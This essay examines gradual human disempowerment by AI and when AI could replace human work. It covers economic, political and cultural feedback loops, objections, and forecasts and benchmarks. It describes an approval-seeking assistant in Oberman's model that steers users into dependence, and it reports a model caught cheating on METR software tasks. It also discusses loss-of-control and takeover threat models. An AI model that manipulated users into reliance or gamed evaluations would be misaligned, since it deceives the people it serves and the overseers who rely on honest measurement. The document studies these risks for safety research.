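All the persuaders in these experiments were strangers. People learn much of their religion, manners and taste from parents and friends they have trusted for years, and a single conversation gives little evidence of whether AI could match their influence. An AI companion, which talks to the same person every day and remembers what she says, might earn similar trust.

AI companions could also make people less relevant to one another directly. Kulveit and colleagues observe that most people cannot get unlimited patience and affection from other humans, but AI can readily supply them. Some users already describe chatbots as close friends, and companies sell AI romantic partners. In *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, the philosopher John Gray calls this a form of "human redundancy" and predicts, without giving figures, that busy people who want instant interaction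 will find human contact "hardly worth the effort".

Wendel reports that in the 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 49 per cent said they used AI at least weekly, up from 36 per cent a year earlier, and 25 per cent said they used it daily, up from 18. Only 17 per cent said they trusted it. The usage figures include people who ask for recipes as well as people who confide in a chatbot every night, so they set only a rough upper limit on how many people use AI for company.

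There is some evidence that people enjoy talking to AI. Participants in the donation experiment rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, but the canvassers were strangers asking for money. In the earlier study of empathy, people rated the AI's empathy higher but preferred to receive empathy from a human when they could choose.

Whether an AI companion replaces anybody depends on what its user would otherwise have done. A housebound widower who talks to a chatbot because nobody visits takes no company away from anyone. But suppose Anna and Ben talk for five hours a week, and Anna starts spending three of those hours with a chatbot. Ben loses three hours of company too, and he may turn to a chatbot himself. People who prefer human friends could therefore lose them because of what others choose. To detect this, researchers would have to do more than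 count users. They would have to track how much time people spend with one another before and after they, or their friends, start using a companion.

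## Whether losses in one area cause losses in the others

People who lose influence in one area could use what they still have elsewhere to win it back. Voters without jobs, for example, could elect a government that taxes AI companies. "Gradual Disempowerment", published in January 2025 and later presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that such rescues may fail, because the same connections can spread the damage. In it, Kulveit and colleagues make six claims:

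1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems responsive through explicit control, such as voting, and through being needed.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward things that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
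5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If several fail together, people may become unable to command resources or change outcomes, and eventually unable even to keep themselves alive.

Owners, states and makers of culture could each stop needing people for separate reasons. But if the economy, the state and culture did not affect one another, people who lost their wages could still rely on their votes.

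### How a loss could spread

Suppose a haulage company replaces its drivers with AI and makes more money. It can spend some of that money lobbying against limits on driverless lorries, while the drivers' union loses its members' fees and has less to spend lobbying for limits. If the company gets its way, more firms replace their drivers and the imbalance grows. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies that have invested heavily in advanced AI already own most of the largest social media sites, which gives them a way to influence public opinion too.

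The loss could also start in politics. Governments decide who may own what, which contracts courts will enforce and how much tax companies pay. Citizens who cannot influence those decisions cannot secure a share of the income from AI, and without an income they have less to spend on campaigns and lawyers.

Attempts to repair one system can put more strain on another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to rely on the government for money even though it no longer needs their taxes. A government that regulates what AI may say to protect people from manipulation gains power over what they hear. Giving voters more direct control over the government would limit that power, but it would also make policy easier to change by manipulating voters.

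*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts with culture, because people get the values they use to govern everything else from their culture. In its account, a distorted culture produces bad politics, which produces bad economic regulation, which speeds up AI adoption and distorts culture further. The paper says recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the source it cites for this is from 2014. Kulveit and colleagues describe each area as influencing the others, so on their account the spiral could start in any of them.

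The same connections can also help people regain influence. Tobacco companies used their money to influence policy for decades, yet many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned smoking in offices. Whether a loss spreads depends on how fast people lose influence and how much their remaining influence helps them regain it.

### An invented example of a tipping point

The numbers in this example are invented. Let e be people's economic influence and p their political influence, each between 0 (none) and 1 (full). Every year each falls by 0.05 as AI replaces people, and regains 0.08 times the other:

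next year's e = e − 0.05 + 0.08 × p

next year's p = p − 0.05 + 0.08 × e.

If both start at 0.7, each regains 0.056 a year, more than the 0.05 it loses, so both recover. If both start at 0.6, each regains only 0.048, so both decline. The threshold between recovery and decline is 0.05 / 0.08 = 0.625.

| Year | Both start at 0.7 | Both start at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
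| 20 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

In the declining case, influence falls by only 0.03 in the first decade but by 0.29 in the fourth, so someone who checked after ten years might conclude that the country was coping well. Waiting would also make the decline harder to reverse. A reform that cut the yearly loss from 0.05 to 0.04 would lower the threshold to 0.5. This would reverse the decline if the reform began in year 20, but not if it began in year 21 or later, because influence would already be below 0.5.

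Strength in one area can make up for weakness in the other, within limits. If political influence starts at 0.9 and economic influence at 0.4, both eventually recover because their average, 0.65, is above the threshold of 0.625. If economic influence starts at 0.3 instead, the average is only 0.6, and both eventually collapse, although economic influence rises for a while first. A few years of rising incomes would therefore not prove that people were safe.

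The main dispute is about how fast people lose and regain influence. If people regained 0.10 times their other kind of influence, the threshold would be 0.5, while at 0.04 their influence would decline even if they started with full influence. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect that AI would make people lose influence faster and regain it more slowly, but they do not estimate either rate.

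### Why the loss might be permanent, or fatal

People have recovered from states that seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is partly because every past system relied on people, so it eventually collapsed if it failed to meet their basic needs. A state that machines could run and defend could neglect those needs without collapsing, and its laws might be too complex for anyone to understand without help from AI. People would then lose the means they used to correct earlier mistakes.

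*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as its collective capacity "to set and reset goals" that determine its future. A town that lets AI run its water supply keeps control in this sense if residents can later demand cleaner water and get it. The paper describes how humanity could lose that capacity through many reasonable decisions to delegate. It also suggests that humanity has been resilient because its many parts tend to fail in different ways. That protection would be weaker if most governments and companies relied on similar AI systems.

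Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to be global because countries compete. A country that kept people in charge might become poorer and weaker than its rivals, so people could end up having the least say in the most powerful economies. More cautious countries would then face pressure to give up their safeguards.

The loss could become fatal if people could neither pay for the land and energy that keep them alive nor force anyone to provide them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to extinction, and they would count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who personally estimates a 50 per cent chance that people will gradually cede the Earth to AGI and die out from causes such as pollution, resource depletion or war.

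The claim that humans will go extinct is harder to defend than the claim that they will permanently lose influence, because it requires that nobody with any control left over the machines will spend even a small part of a vast economy on keeping people alive. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to the paper, adds that a slow decline would give people time to understand the problem and that, if everyone were in danger, everyone would have a strong reason to solve it. The tipping-point example shows how people could still wait too long, but it assumes that they don't resist more as they lose more, though real people might.

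### Whether people would fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes gradual scenarios. His main objection is that Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that makes losses worse but leave out the feedback that would slow or reverse them. He does not deny that one loss can lead to another. He wants forecasts to specify "social mechanisms", the recurring processes through which people and institutions affect what a technology does.

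Workers who lose their jobs may blame AI companies, form a movement with others who feel threatened, and demand limits on AI. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička thinks the people AI displaces may be better at organising than those workers were, because many are highly skilled professionals. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party controls companies more tightly than either.

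Resistance might begin before AI could replace most people. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of an AI takeover could likewise lead governments to restrict AI early enough to prevent one. He calls such a disruption a "social singularity" and says it could come before any breakthrough in the technology.

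Adding resistance to the tipping-point example can remove the tipping point. Suppose that each year people also regain 5% of the influence they lack. If both kinds of influence start at 0.6, this adds 0.02 a year to each, far more than the net loss of 0.002. People would then recover from any starting point above zero. If they regained only 1%, the tipping point would remain but fall to about 0.57.

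Jedlička's historical cases are better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed. He acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only a brief effect, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss protest, but they expect automated surveillance and policing to suppress it, so resistance might be weakest when people had the most reason to resist. Jedlička's point about differences between countries is a stronger objection to the claim that the loss would be global, because one large, secure group of countries that kept people in charge would refute it.

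A LessWrong commenter on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues asked for more concrete steps, including how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. The commenter also asked why, if people were starving while the economy built gold statues to AI gods, a politician couldn't win by promising to stop it. The second question is hard to answer if elections still work, because starving voters would be easy to persuade. The paper's argument is more plausible if people lose control while they are still comfortable and see no reason to object.

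### Whether loyal AI would prevent the loss

Another objection is that a loyal AI system, meaning one that does what its user wants, would warn her before she lost her influence and help her keep it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI is loyal, a few people will probably gain enormous power, rather than everyone losing it. It guesses that a world in which AI is loyal and everyone still loses power is one-tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by disloyal AI. How reassuring this is for most people depends on who has the loyal AI.

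*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, by a co-author of the original paper, argues that even if everybody had a loyal AI assistant, companies and states would have assistants too, and probably better ones. Somebody who sues a large company today may face better lawyers, but those lawyers are still human. In future, her cheap assistant might face a system that used vastly more computing power. Companies would also find it easier to coordinate internally, because their AI systems could share all their information, while employees today often misunderstand one another. The assistants of a million individuals would find it harder to coordinate because they would be serving different goals.

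One commenter replied that assistants whose owners shared the same values could coordinate much better than human negotiators. Another proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful assistant and let the assistants debate in a giant parliament. The co-author thinks assistants would help, but that people also need a state designed to protect their power. Citizens would have to create such a state before they lost the influence to do so.

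If only officials and business leaders have loyal AI, they should be able to keep their own power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether a few dozen leaders with truthful advisers would compete so recklessly that they all lost control. Kulveit replied that leaders often serve their institutions more than they direct them, and that an institution's AI would be loyal to the institution. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects revenue in His Majesty's name, although the king has little say in how the money is spent. A commenter objected that English kings lost their powers through civil war and revolution, which is closer to a violent takeover than a gradual one. The outcome for everyone outside the leadership would be much the same whether or not the leaders kept their power.

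Loyal assistants might also compete for owners who cannot afford restraint. Consider two rival countries that must each decide whether people or AI systems will command their armies. In this invented example, the numbers are the yearly benefit to each country:

| | Rival keeps people in command | Rival hands command to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps people in command | 10 each | 4 for the country, 12 for its rival |
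| Country hands command to AI | 12 for the country, 4 for its rival | 7 each |

A country does better by handing command to AI whatever its rival does, so a loyal adviser would recommend doing so. If both countries follow that advice, each gets a payoff of 7 instead of the 10 it would have had if neither had handed over command.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that leaders would face such choices repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. For example, a country might get 10 a year from keeping an agreement, or 12 in the first year and 7 a year afterwards from cheating. It would do better to keep the agreement if it valued next year's benefit more than 40 per cent as much as this year's. But this works only if each side can detect cheating and neither can win outright first. The essay also notes that one country's AI might be unable to verify another's without inspecting that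 AI's training data and code, which the other country might not allow.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a comment on behalf of the original paper does not claim to know how this would turn out. It says the crucial question is whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. AI diplomats might negotiate an end to an arms race, or they might prevent a settlement by racing to commit to threats before the other side does.

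### When advice creates dependence

An AI assistant that pleases its user may not serve her interests. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers a future in which companies could build truthful AI but stop offering it because customers prefer flattery. Oberman's *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how an AI that can only give advice might still take control from the person it advises.

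He gives the example of somebody who asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she cannot find the way by herself. Her goals have not changed, but she has stopped overruling the advice. In the model, reliance changes like this:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε),

where ε is the share of her behaviour that follows the advice, δ is how quickly reliance fades with disuse, and η is how strongly a message builds it. Flattering messages might have a high η.

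Oberman then supposes that the assistant acts to maximise its user's approval. A message that builds dependence gets 0.1 less approval than the most helpful answer, but it raises ε from 0 to 0.01. People who rely on the assistant more also approve of it more, so every later exchange brings 0.01 of extra approval. If each exchange counts for 5 per cent less than the one before and reliance does not fade, the extra approval adds up to about 0.097 over a session of 15 exchanges and 0.102 over 16. Building dependence therefore increases total approval only in sessions of at least 16 exchanges. With no limit on the session, the assistant would keep building dependence for 64 exchanges, until the user followed its advice about 47 per cent of the time.

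In Oberman's example, the user wants to do a difficult task, but the assistant can steer her towards an easier one. Once she follows 47 per cent of its advice, she can be sure of doing the task she values only about 53 per cent of the time.

He uses the model to compare safeguards. Checking before launch that each message has only a limited effect would not help, because every message would pass while reliance kept growing. A permanent cap on reliance would preserve most of the user's ability to get what she wants by her own choices, but the assistant could still gain by building reliance up to the cap. Erasing the assistant's memory after short enough sessions would remove that incentive, although a trusting user might start each session ready to follow whatever it said. Neither the cap nor the memory erasure would undo the effects of earlier advice or restore lost skills, and both would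 make helpful assistants less useful.

The proofs assume a user who either obeys the advice or does what she would have done anyway. Real people also learn from advice and use it to form their own plans. The model still shows that loyalty, if it means seeking approval, does not necessarily protect a person's influence. Oberman adds that his guarantees cover one relationship at a time. In a whole society, the officials who set and enforced a cap might depend on AI advice too.

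### Measuring and preserving human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose several ways to measure the loss. Each could reveal part of the problem, but most would record who does the work more reliably than who decides:

| Measure | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of national income, separate from labour and capital | Income moving away from human work | Whether ordinary people own the AI |
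| Spending by AI without human supervision | AI becoming a buyer in its own right | Whether owners could stop it |
| Complexity of legislation | Laws that people cannot follow without AI | Simple laws that people cannot change |
| AI's role in courts and security forces | States needing fewer human officials | Who controls the AI |
| AI's role in lobbying and financial regulation | Economic power turning into political power | Deals made in private |
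| Number and depth of relationships with AI | People turning to AI for company or advice | Whether it replaces other people |

A more direct test would be to see what happens when people try to change course. 80,000 Hours, summarizing the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, imagines a company board that overrules its AI and sees the share price plummet, and officials who do not understand their AI systems well enough to change them. Researchers could record how often real boards and ministers overrule AI, whether their decisions take effect and what losses follow. A tax office could also work without its AI for a week each year to show whether employees still had the skills to take over. Neither of Oberman's safeguards would protect those skills.

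Governments could try to preserve those skills. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates institutions that keep moving money and experts from long-term problems to visible crises. As the institutions hand more decisions to AI, people lose the ability to question those decisions. In the simulation, within 15 to 20 years that ability falls too low to recover. Safeguards such as procedures for contesting AI decisions delay this to between 25 and 35 years but do not prevent it. These figures come from the simulation's assumptions, not from observations of real institutions.

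Sahoo proposes protected budgets for preventing future problems, a rule that people must deliberate over the most important decisions themselves, and "firewalls" between the economy, politics and culture, such as limits on corporate political speech. The firewalls could stop an AI company from buying favourable laws, but complete separation would also stop voters from taxing it. In the tipping-point example, if neither kind of influence could help restore the other, both would fall to zero from any starting point. A firewall would therefore have to keep money out of politics while still letting elected governments regulate the economy.

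Kulveit and colleagues suggest limiting what AI may own, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and making AI's work easier for people to understand. They regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more profit it costs them, and because countries would have to adopt the limits together. They say nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, but that slowing it could give people time to make one.

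## How strong the case is for "within decades"

How long people have to plan depends on which of four events a forecaster is predicting: capability, cost, adoption or independence. In a tax office, these would happen in different years. The first is when software can handle any tax return as well as the staff do, and the second is when the software and the wages of whoever checks it cost less than the staff. Adoption is when the office replaces its staff. Independence is when the office would run just as well without anyone who works there, repairs its servers or keeps the electricity on. People stop being needed only at independence, but most published forecasts are about capability.

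The dates need not come in that order. A firm may adopt AI because it is cheaper than people, even if its work is worse, and an army might stop needing soldiers while the country still needs farmers. Harari's ten-year remark fits none of the four, because people could stop understanding the financial system while it still depended on them.

Different problems could delay each date. Capability would come later if researchers ran short of chips, data or ideas. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that AI researchers work towards ambiguous goals and wait a long time to learn whether a new algorithm has helped. High chip rents and mistakes that people have to catch would delay the cost date. Adoption takes time because managers have to redesign jobs, contracts have to expire and parliaments sometimes have to change the law. A single kind of work that is hard to automate, such as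 repairing power lines after a storm, could delay independence.

### Three old deadlines

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped to found AI research, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. That deadline passed in 1985, and 41 years later machines still cannot do all human work. Simon was predicting only what machines would be able to do. He did not expect mass unemployment, because he thought people would move to work in which they had a comparative advantage.

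In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec, whose free-market forecast Joy quoted, estimated the brain's computing power at about 10 trillion operations a second. He expected supercomputers to match it by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. Manufacturers beat both dates, and one H100 chip now does about 200 times as many operations a second as his estimate for the brain, though simpler ones. Yet the supercomputers of 2010 could do hardly any human jobs, because nobody knew how to write or train the software. This is a reason to be cautious about any forecast based on counting compute doublings until machines match human brains.

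Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away. By 2023, chatbots could write essays and pass exams, but nobody had built a machine that surpassed people generally.

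All three men are famous partly for these predictions, so they are not a fair sample for estimating how often such forecasts fail. Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, expecting in six months what took between six and 18. But 18 months is a short test, and a forecaster who is right about next year's models could still be wrong about how quickly hospitals will use them.

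The expected date has also stopped receding. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the median expert in their poll saw an even chance of human-level machines by about 2040 to 2050. More than ten years after that poll, several surveys still give dates in the 2040s. Unlike Simon's successors, these respondents, who differ from one survey to the next, have so far not postponed the date as it approached.

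### What current forecasters are dating

The Forecasting Research Institute asks an unusually exact question. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists estimated when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. The institute defines AGI more narrowly than elsewhere in these pages, as an AI system on sale to the public that meets two conditions:

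1. In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median expected year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median year of 2047. People who quote "AGI by 2050" usually leave out the condition that it happens before 2100. Taking that into account, the experts' figures give roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), although combining medians this way is only approximate.

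An AI could meet this definition without putting anyone out of work, because it could cost four times as much as an accountant and would not need to do physical work such as plumbing. The institute's question is therefore about capability at office work, with a generous limit on cost.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower event, the arrival of an "automated coder". *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, published in August 2026, moves the project's estimates of that date slightly earlier. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company with that preference could still want both, just as a farmer who would rather lose his labourers than his tractor may go on employing labourers. Even an accurate date for the automated coder would therefore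 not establish when AI companies will stop needing programmers.

These forecasts change quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their AGI forecasts later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. In January, Kokotajlo gave a range of 2027 to 2195 for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, with a 10 per cent chance on each side. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that by November he thought an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "after all".

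Much of the alarm in November came from a report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping. If that held everywhere, a forecaster who had expected a capability to take another 16 years at the old speed would now expect it in eight. But METR measured the pace at one company, using scores on well-specified tests, and Mother Jones notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary.

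Faster research might not lead to an explosion either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters gave only an 18 per cent chance that six years of progress would soon be compressed into two, even assuming AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

People who build AI expect much more from it than other workers do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that over half of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. The staff see new models early, but many of them write software, which AI does unusually well. Among people who use AI at work, 59 per cent of the staff and 26 per cent of other adults said it cut a task to a quarter of the time or less. Both groups may therefore be describing their own jobs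 accurately.

### Every task and every occupation

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI journals and at leading conferences. Its newest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), in the Hungarian business press, respondents as a group saw an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they saw an even chance by 2098.

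| Survey taken | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap makes little logical sense, because an occupation consists of tasks. If a machine could do all of a surgeon's tasks better and more cheaply, it could do the surgeon's job, so occupations should be automated no later than tasks.

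Both dates are about what machines could do at a competitive price, whether or not anybody uses them. AI Impacts defines full automation of labour as the point when, for any occupation, "machines could be built" to do it better and more cheaply. For the question about tasks, its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) shows that respondents were told to "Think feasibility, not adoption." *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, takes the later date to include economic deployment as well as capability, but the definitions do not support that reading.

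Respondents may nonetheless have read the questions differently. The question about tasks excluded work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, but someone thinking about whole occupations might still think of priests and prime ministers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that some respondents expect people to bar AI from at least one job. He also quotes the survey's organisers, who say they do not know what explains the gap, but that it would seem to come from the framing if both questions concern the same event.

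The question about occupations may also bring harder cases to mind, such as a midwife at a difficult birth, whereas "every task" might make a researcher picture a steadily improving chatbot. Neither date is clearly more reliable. Anyone who cites 2042 has to explain why researchers gave a date two generations later to a similar question. The 2098 date is a forecast of when machines will be able to do every job, not of when they will have replaced the last workers.

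Only about 10 per cent of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited to take its survey replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less. The answers date from December 2024, before most of the progress that Todd says forecasters missed.

### What AI can do for pay

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Its researchers collect software tasks, record how long each takes a skilled person, and find the task length at which a model succeeds 50 or 80 per cent of the time. In April 2026 the longest horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

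Eighty per cent would be a poor success rate for an employee working alone. If she had five such tasks in a week and each succeeded independently, she would have a 33 per cent chance (0.8^5) of completing them all. METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours, a length newer models can reach at the 50 per cent success level. Models may also cheat. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way.

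The best current test of how well AI does paid remote work is the Remote Labor Index, made by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company. It contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. One project is to make a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another is to make a one-minute advertisement for a tree-care company.

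When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5, up from a best score of 2.5 per cent less than eight months earlier. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 then reached 41.3 per cent, in figures Anthropic published in November 2026. That is about four doublings in roughly a year, but only one more is possible because the score cannot exceed 100 per cent. Hinchcliffe warns that the figure does not mean that 41.3 per cent of jobs will disappear.

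Time horizons do not fit this work, because the Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer. The agents finished some digital art in minutes but could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A forecaster who extends METR's trend to month-long tasks is therefore forecasting software development and perhaps little else.

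The freelance projects also allow a rough estimate of when AI becomes cheaper. A client who tries AI first, and hires a person if it fails, saves money when

p × v > c + k,

where p is the chance that the AI's work is good enough, v what a person would charge, c the cost of running the AI, and k the cost of checking the result. The 240 projects were worth over $140,000 in total, or about $580 each. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 a project. At a success rate of 15.8 per cent, the expected saving is about $92, so a client who spent the full $150 would lose money. At 41.3 per cent it is about $240, leaving $90 to pay for checking.

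This assumes that Fable 5.2 needs no larger budget and succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects. Scale AI gives a median price of only $200, so AI would still lose money on many small jobs. But clients could save more by sending AI only the kinds of work it does well. Checking remains expensive because AI is bad at it. An automated judge accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 per cent, partly because the judge did not open the files in the right programs as a client would.

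Freelance projects come with a clear brief, whereas employees often have to work out what somebody wants. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research. The leading models earned 65 per cent of the marks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Meanwhile, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it out so that a computer can check every step.

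*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a broader study, suggests that progress will arrive gradually across many jobs. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from about 60 per cent in mid-2024 to over 70 per cent in late 2025. If the trend continues, the rate will reach between 88 and 97 per cent on most such tasks by 2030. But success means work of minimally sufficient quality, and the sample excludes tasks that a language model could not attempt, such as lifting a patient.

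### Who uses AI, and who has lost work

Firms are adopting AI more slowly than it is improving. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they use it rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026. At that rate, six percentage points a year, the share would take about 11 years to reach 90 per cent. This is not a forecast, because new technologies often spread faster once early users have shown what works.

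The Census figure is also a poor guide to how many workers AI has replaced. A law firm counts as a user whether one partner drafts emails with a chatbot or the firm has replaced all its paralegals with AI. Large firms may adopt AI sooner than small ones, which would make the share of workers affected higher than the share of firms using it.

Employment data are more direct evidence. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 19 per cent behind that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. One would expect this pattern early in adoption, because employers can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, as Drago and Laine describe.

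Other researchers doubt that AI is the cause. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it had little connection with whether their employers had adopted AI. Davis (2026) found that employment in the American sectors most exposed to AI had lagged behind the rest since late 2022, but wages in those sectors had not fallen. The wage finding is ambiguous, since average pay can stay level because a firm has fewer low-paid beginners. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, reports that many economists blame high interest rates for graduate unemployment and suspect some companies of citing AI to disguise bad management.

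If interest rates are responsible, hiring of young programmers should recover once borrowing has been cheap for a while, even at firms that use AI heavily. If AI is responsible, the gap should widen first at those firms. The Danish result counts against AI as the main cause so far. However, as Duvenaud suggests, firms may hire fewer beginners before adopting AI because they expect it to improve, and a comparison of adopters with non-adopters would not show this effect.

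### How much later independence might come

The evidence is most useful for estimating when AI will become capable, mainly of work that people do on a computer. Some obstacle would have to stop scores from rising as they have since 2024 for competent AI office work to arrive only after 2060. If it is to arrive by 2028, models that still fall short of an Epoch AI employee would have to learn to handle vague instructions and missing context within two years. The 2030s and 2040s fit the evidence without either assumption, but this range is tentative because so few trends of this sort have run to completion.

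The date by which AI could do physical work is harder to estimate. Hinchcliffe reports that Fable 5.2 succeeded in 64.9 per cent of tests on RoboDojo, in which an AI controls two simulated robot arms, while GPT-6 Astra managed 29.8 per cent. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the simulation leaves out problems that arise in real physical work, such as worn parts, leaks and animals that bite.

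Once AI can do a job, the cost of using it is easier to estimate, but each job needs its own estimate, and changes in chip rents could raise or lower the cost. The adoption data cover a few years in which AI was much weaker than it is now. They show that firms have not yet replaced most of their staff, but they are weak evidence of what firms will do with AI that can work alone for a month.

Hardly any evidence bears on independence. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15 per cent a year. Even then, workers would receive 45 per cent of national income, down from 60. Nearly one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed, but the economy would still halt if the rest stopped working. The scenario is based on an assumption about how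 fast AI improves, not a forecast.

Manufacturing alone could add many years. If replacing the world's manual workers took 1.6 billion robots, and factories made 100,000 in the first year and doubled their output every year, they would need about 14 years. Doubling output every six months would shorten that to about eight, but only if mines, power stations and chip factories grew just as fast. If suitable robots became available in 2045, these invented figures would put independence in the 2050s, provided that no law or hard-to-automate task delayed it further. Independence within decades is therefore possible, but the estimate depends almost entirely on assumptions about things that nobody has built yet.

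More direct evidence would come from a power station, a chip factory and a port that each ran for several years with nobody on site or on call. Operators of highly automated plants still call in an engineer when something unexpected breaks.

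## What people lose when nobody needs their work

If machines could run the power stations and ports by themselves, people could stop working without causing shortages. Restrepo ends his chapter on AGI by describing what people would lose. He writes that work gave them "the sense that they would be missed". The economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today, but with AGI it would hardly slow down, even though people could still have jobs and earn more on average than before.

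In his model, once the labour share has fallen to 0.1 per cent, half the workforce could leave and output would drop by only about 0.05 per cent. An economy growing by 20 per cent a year would make that up in about a day.

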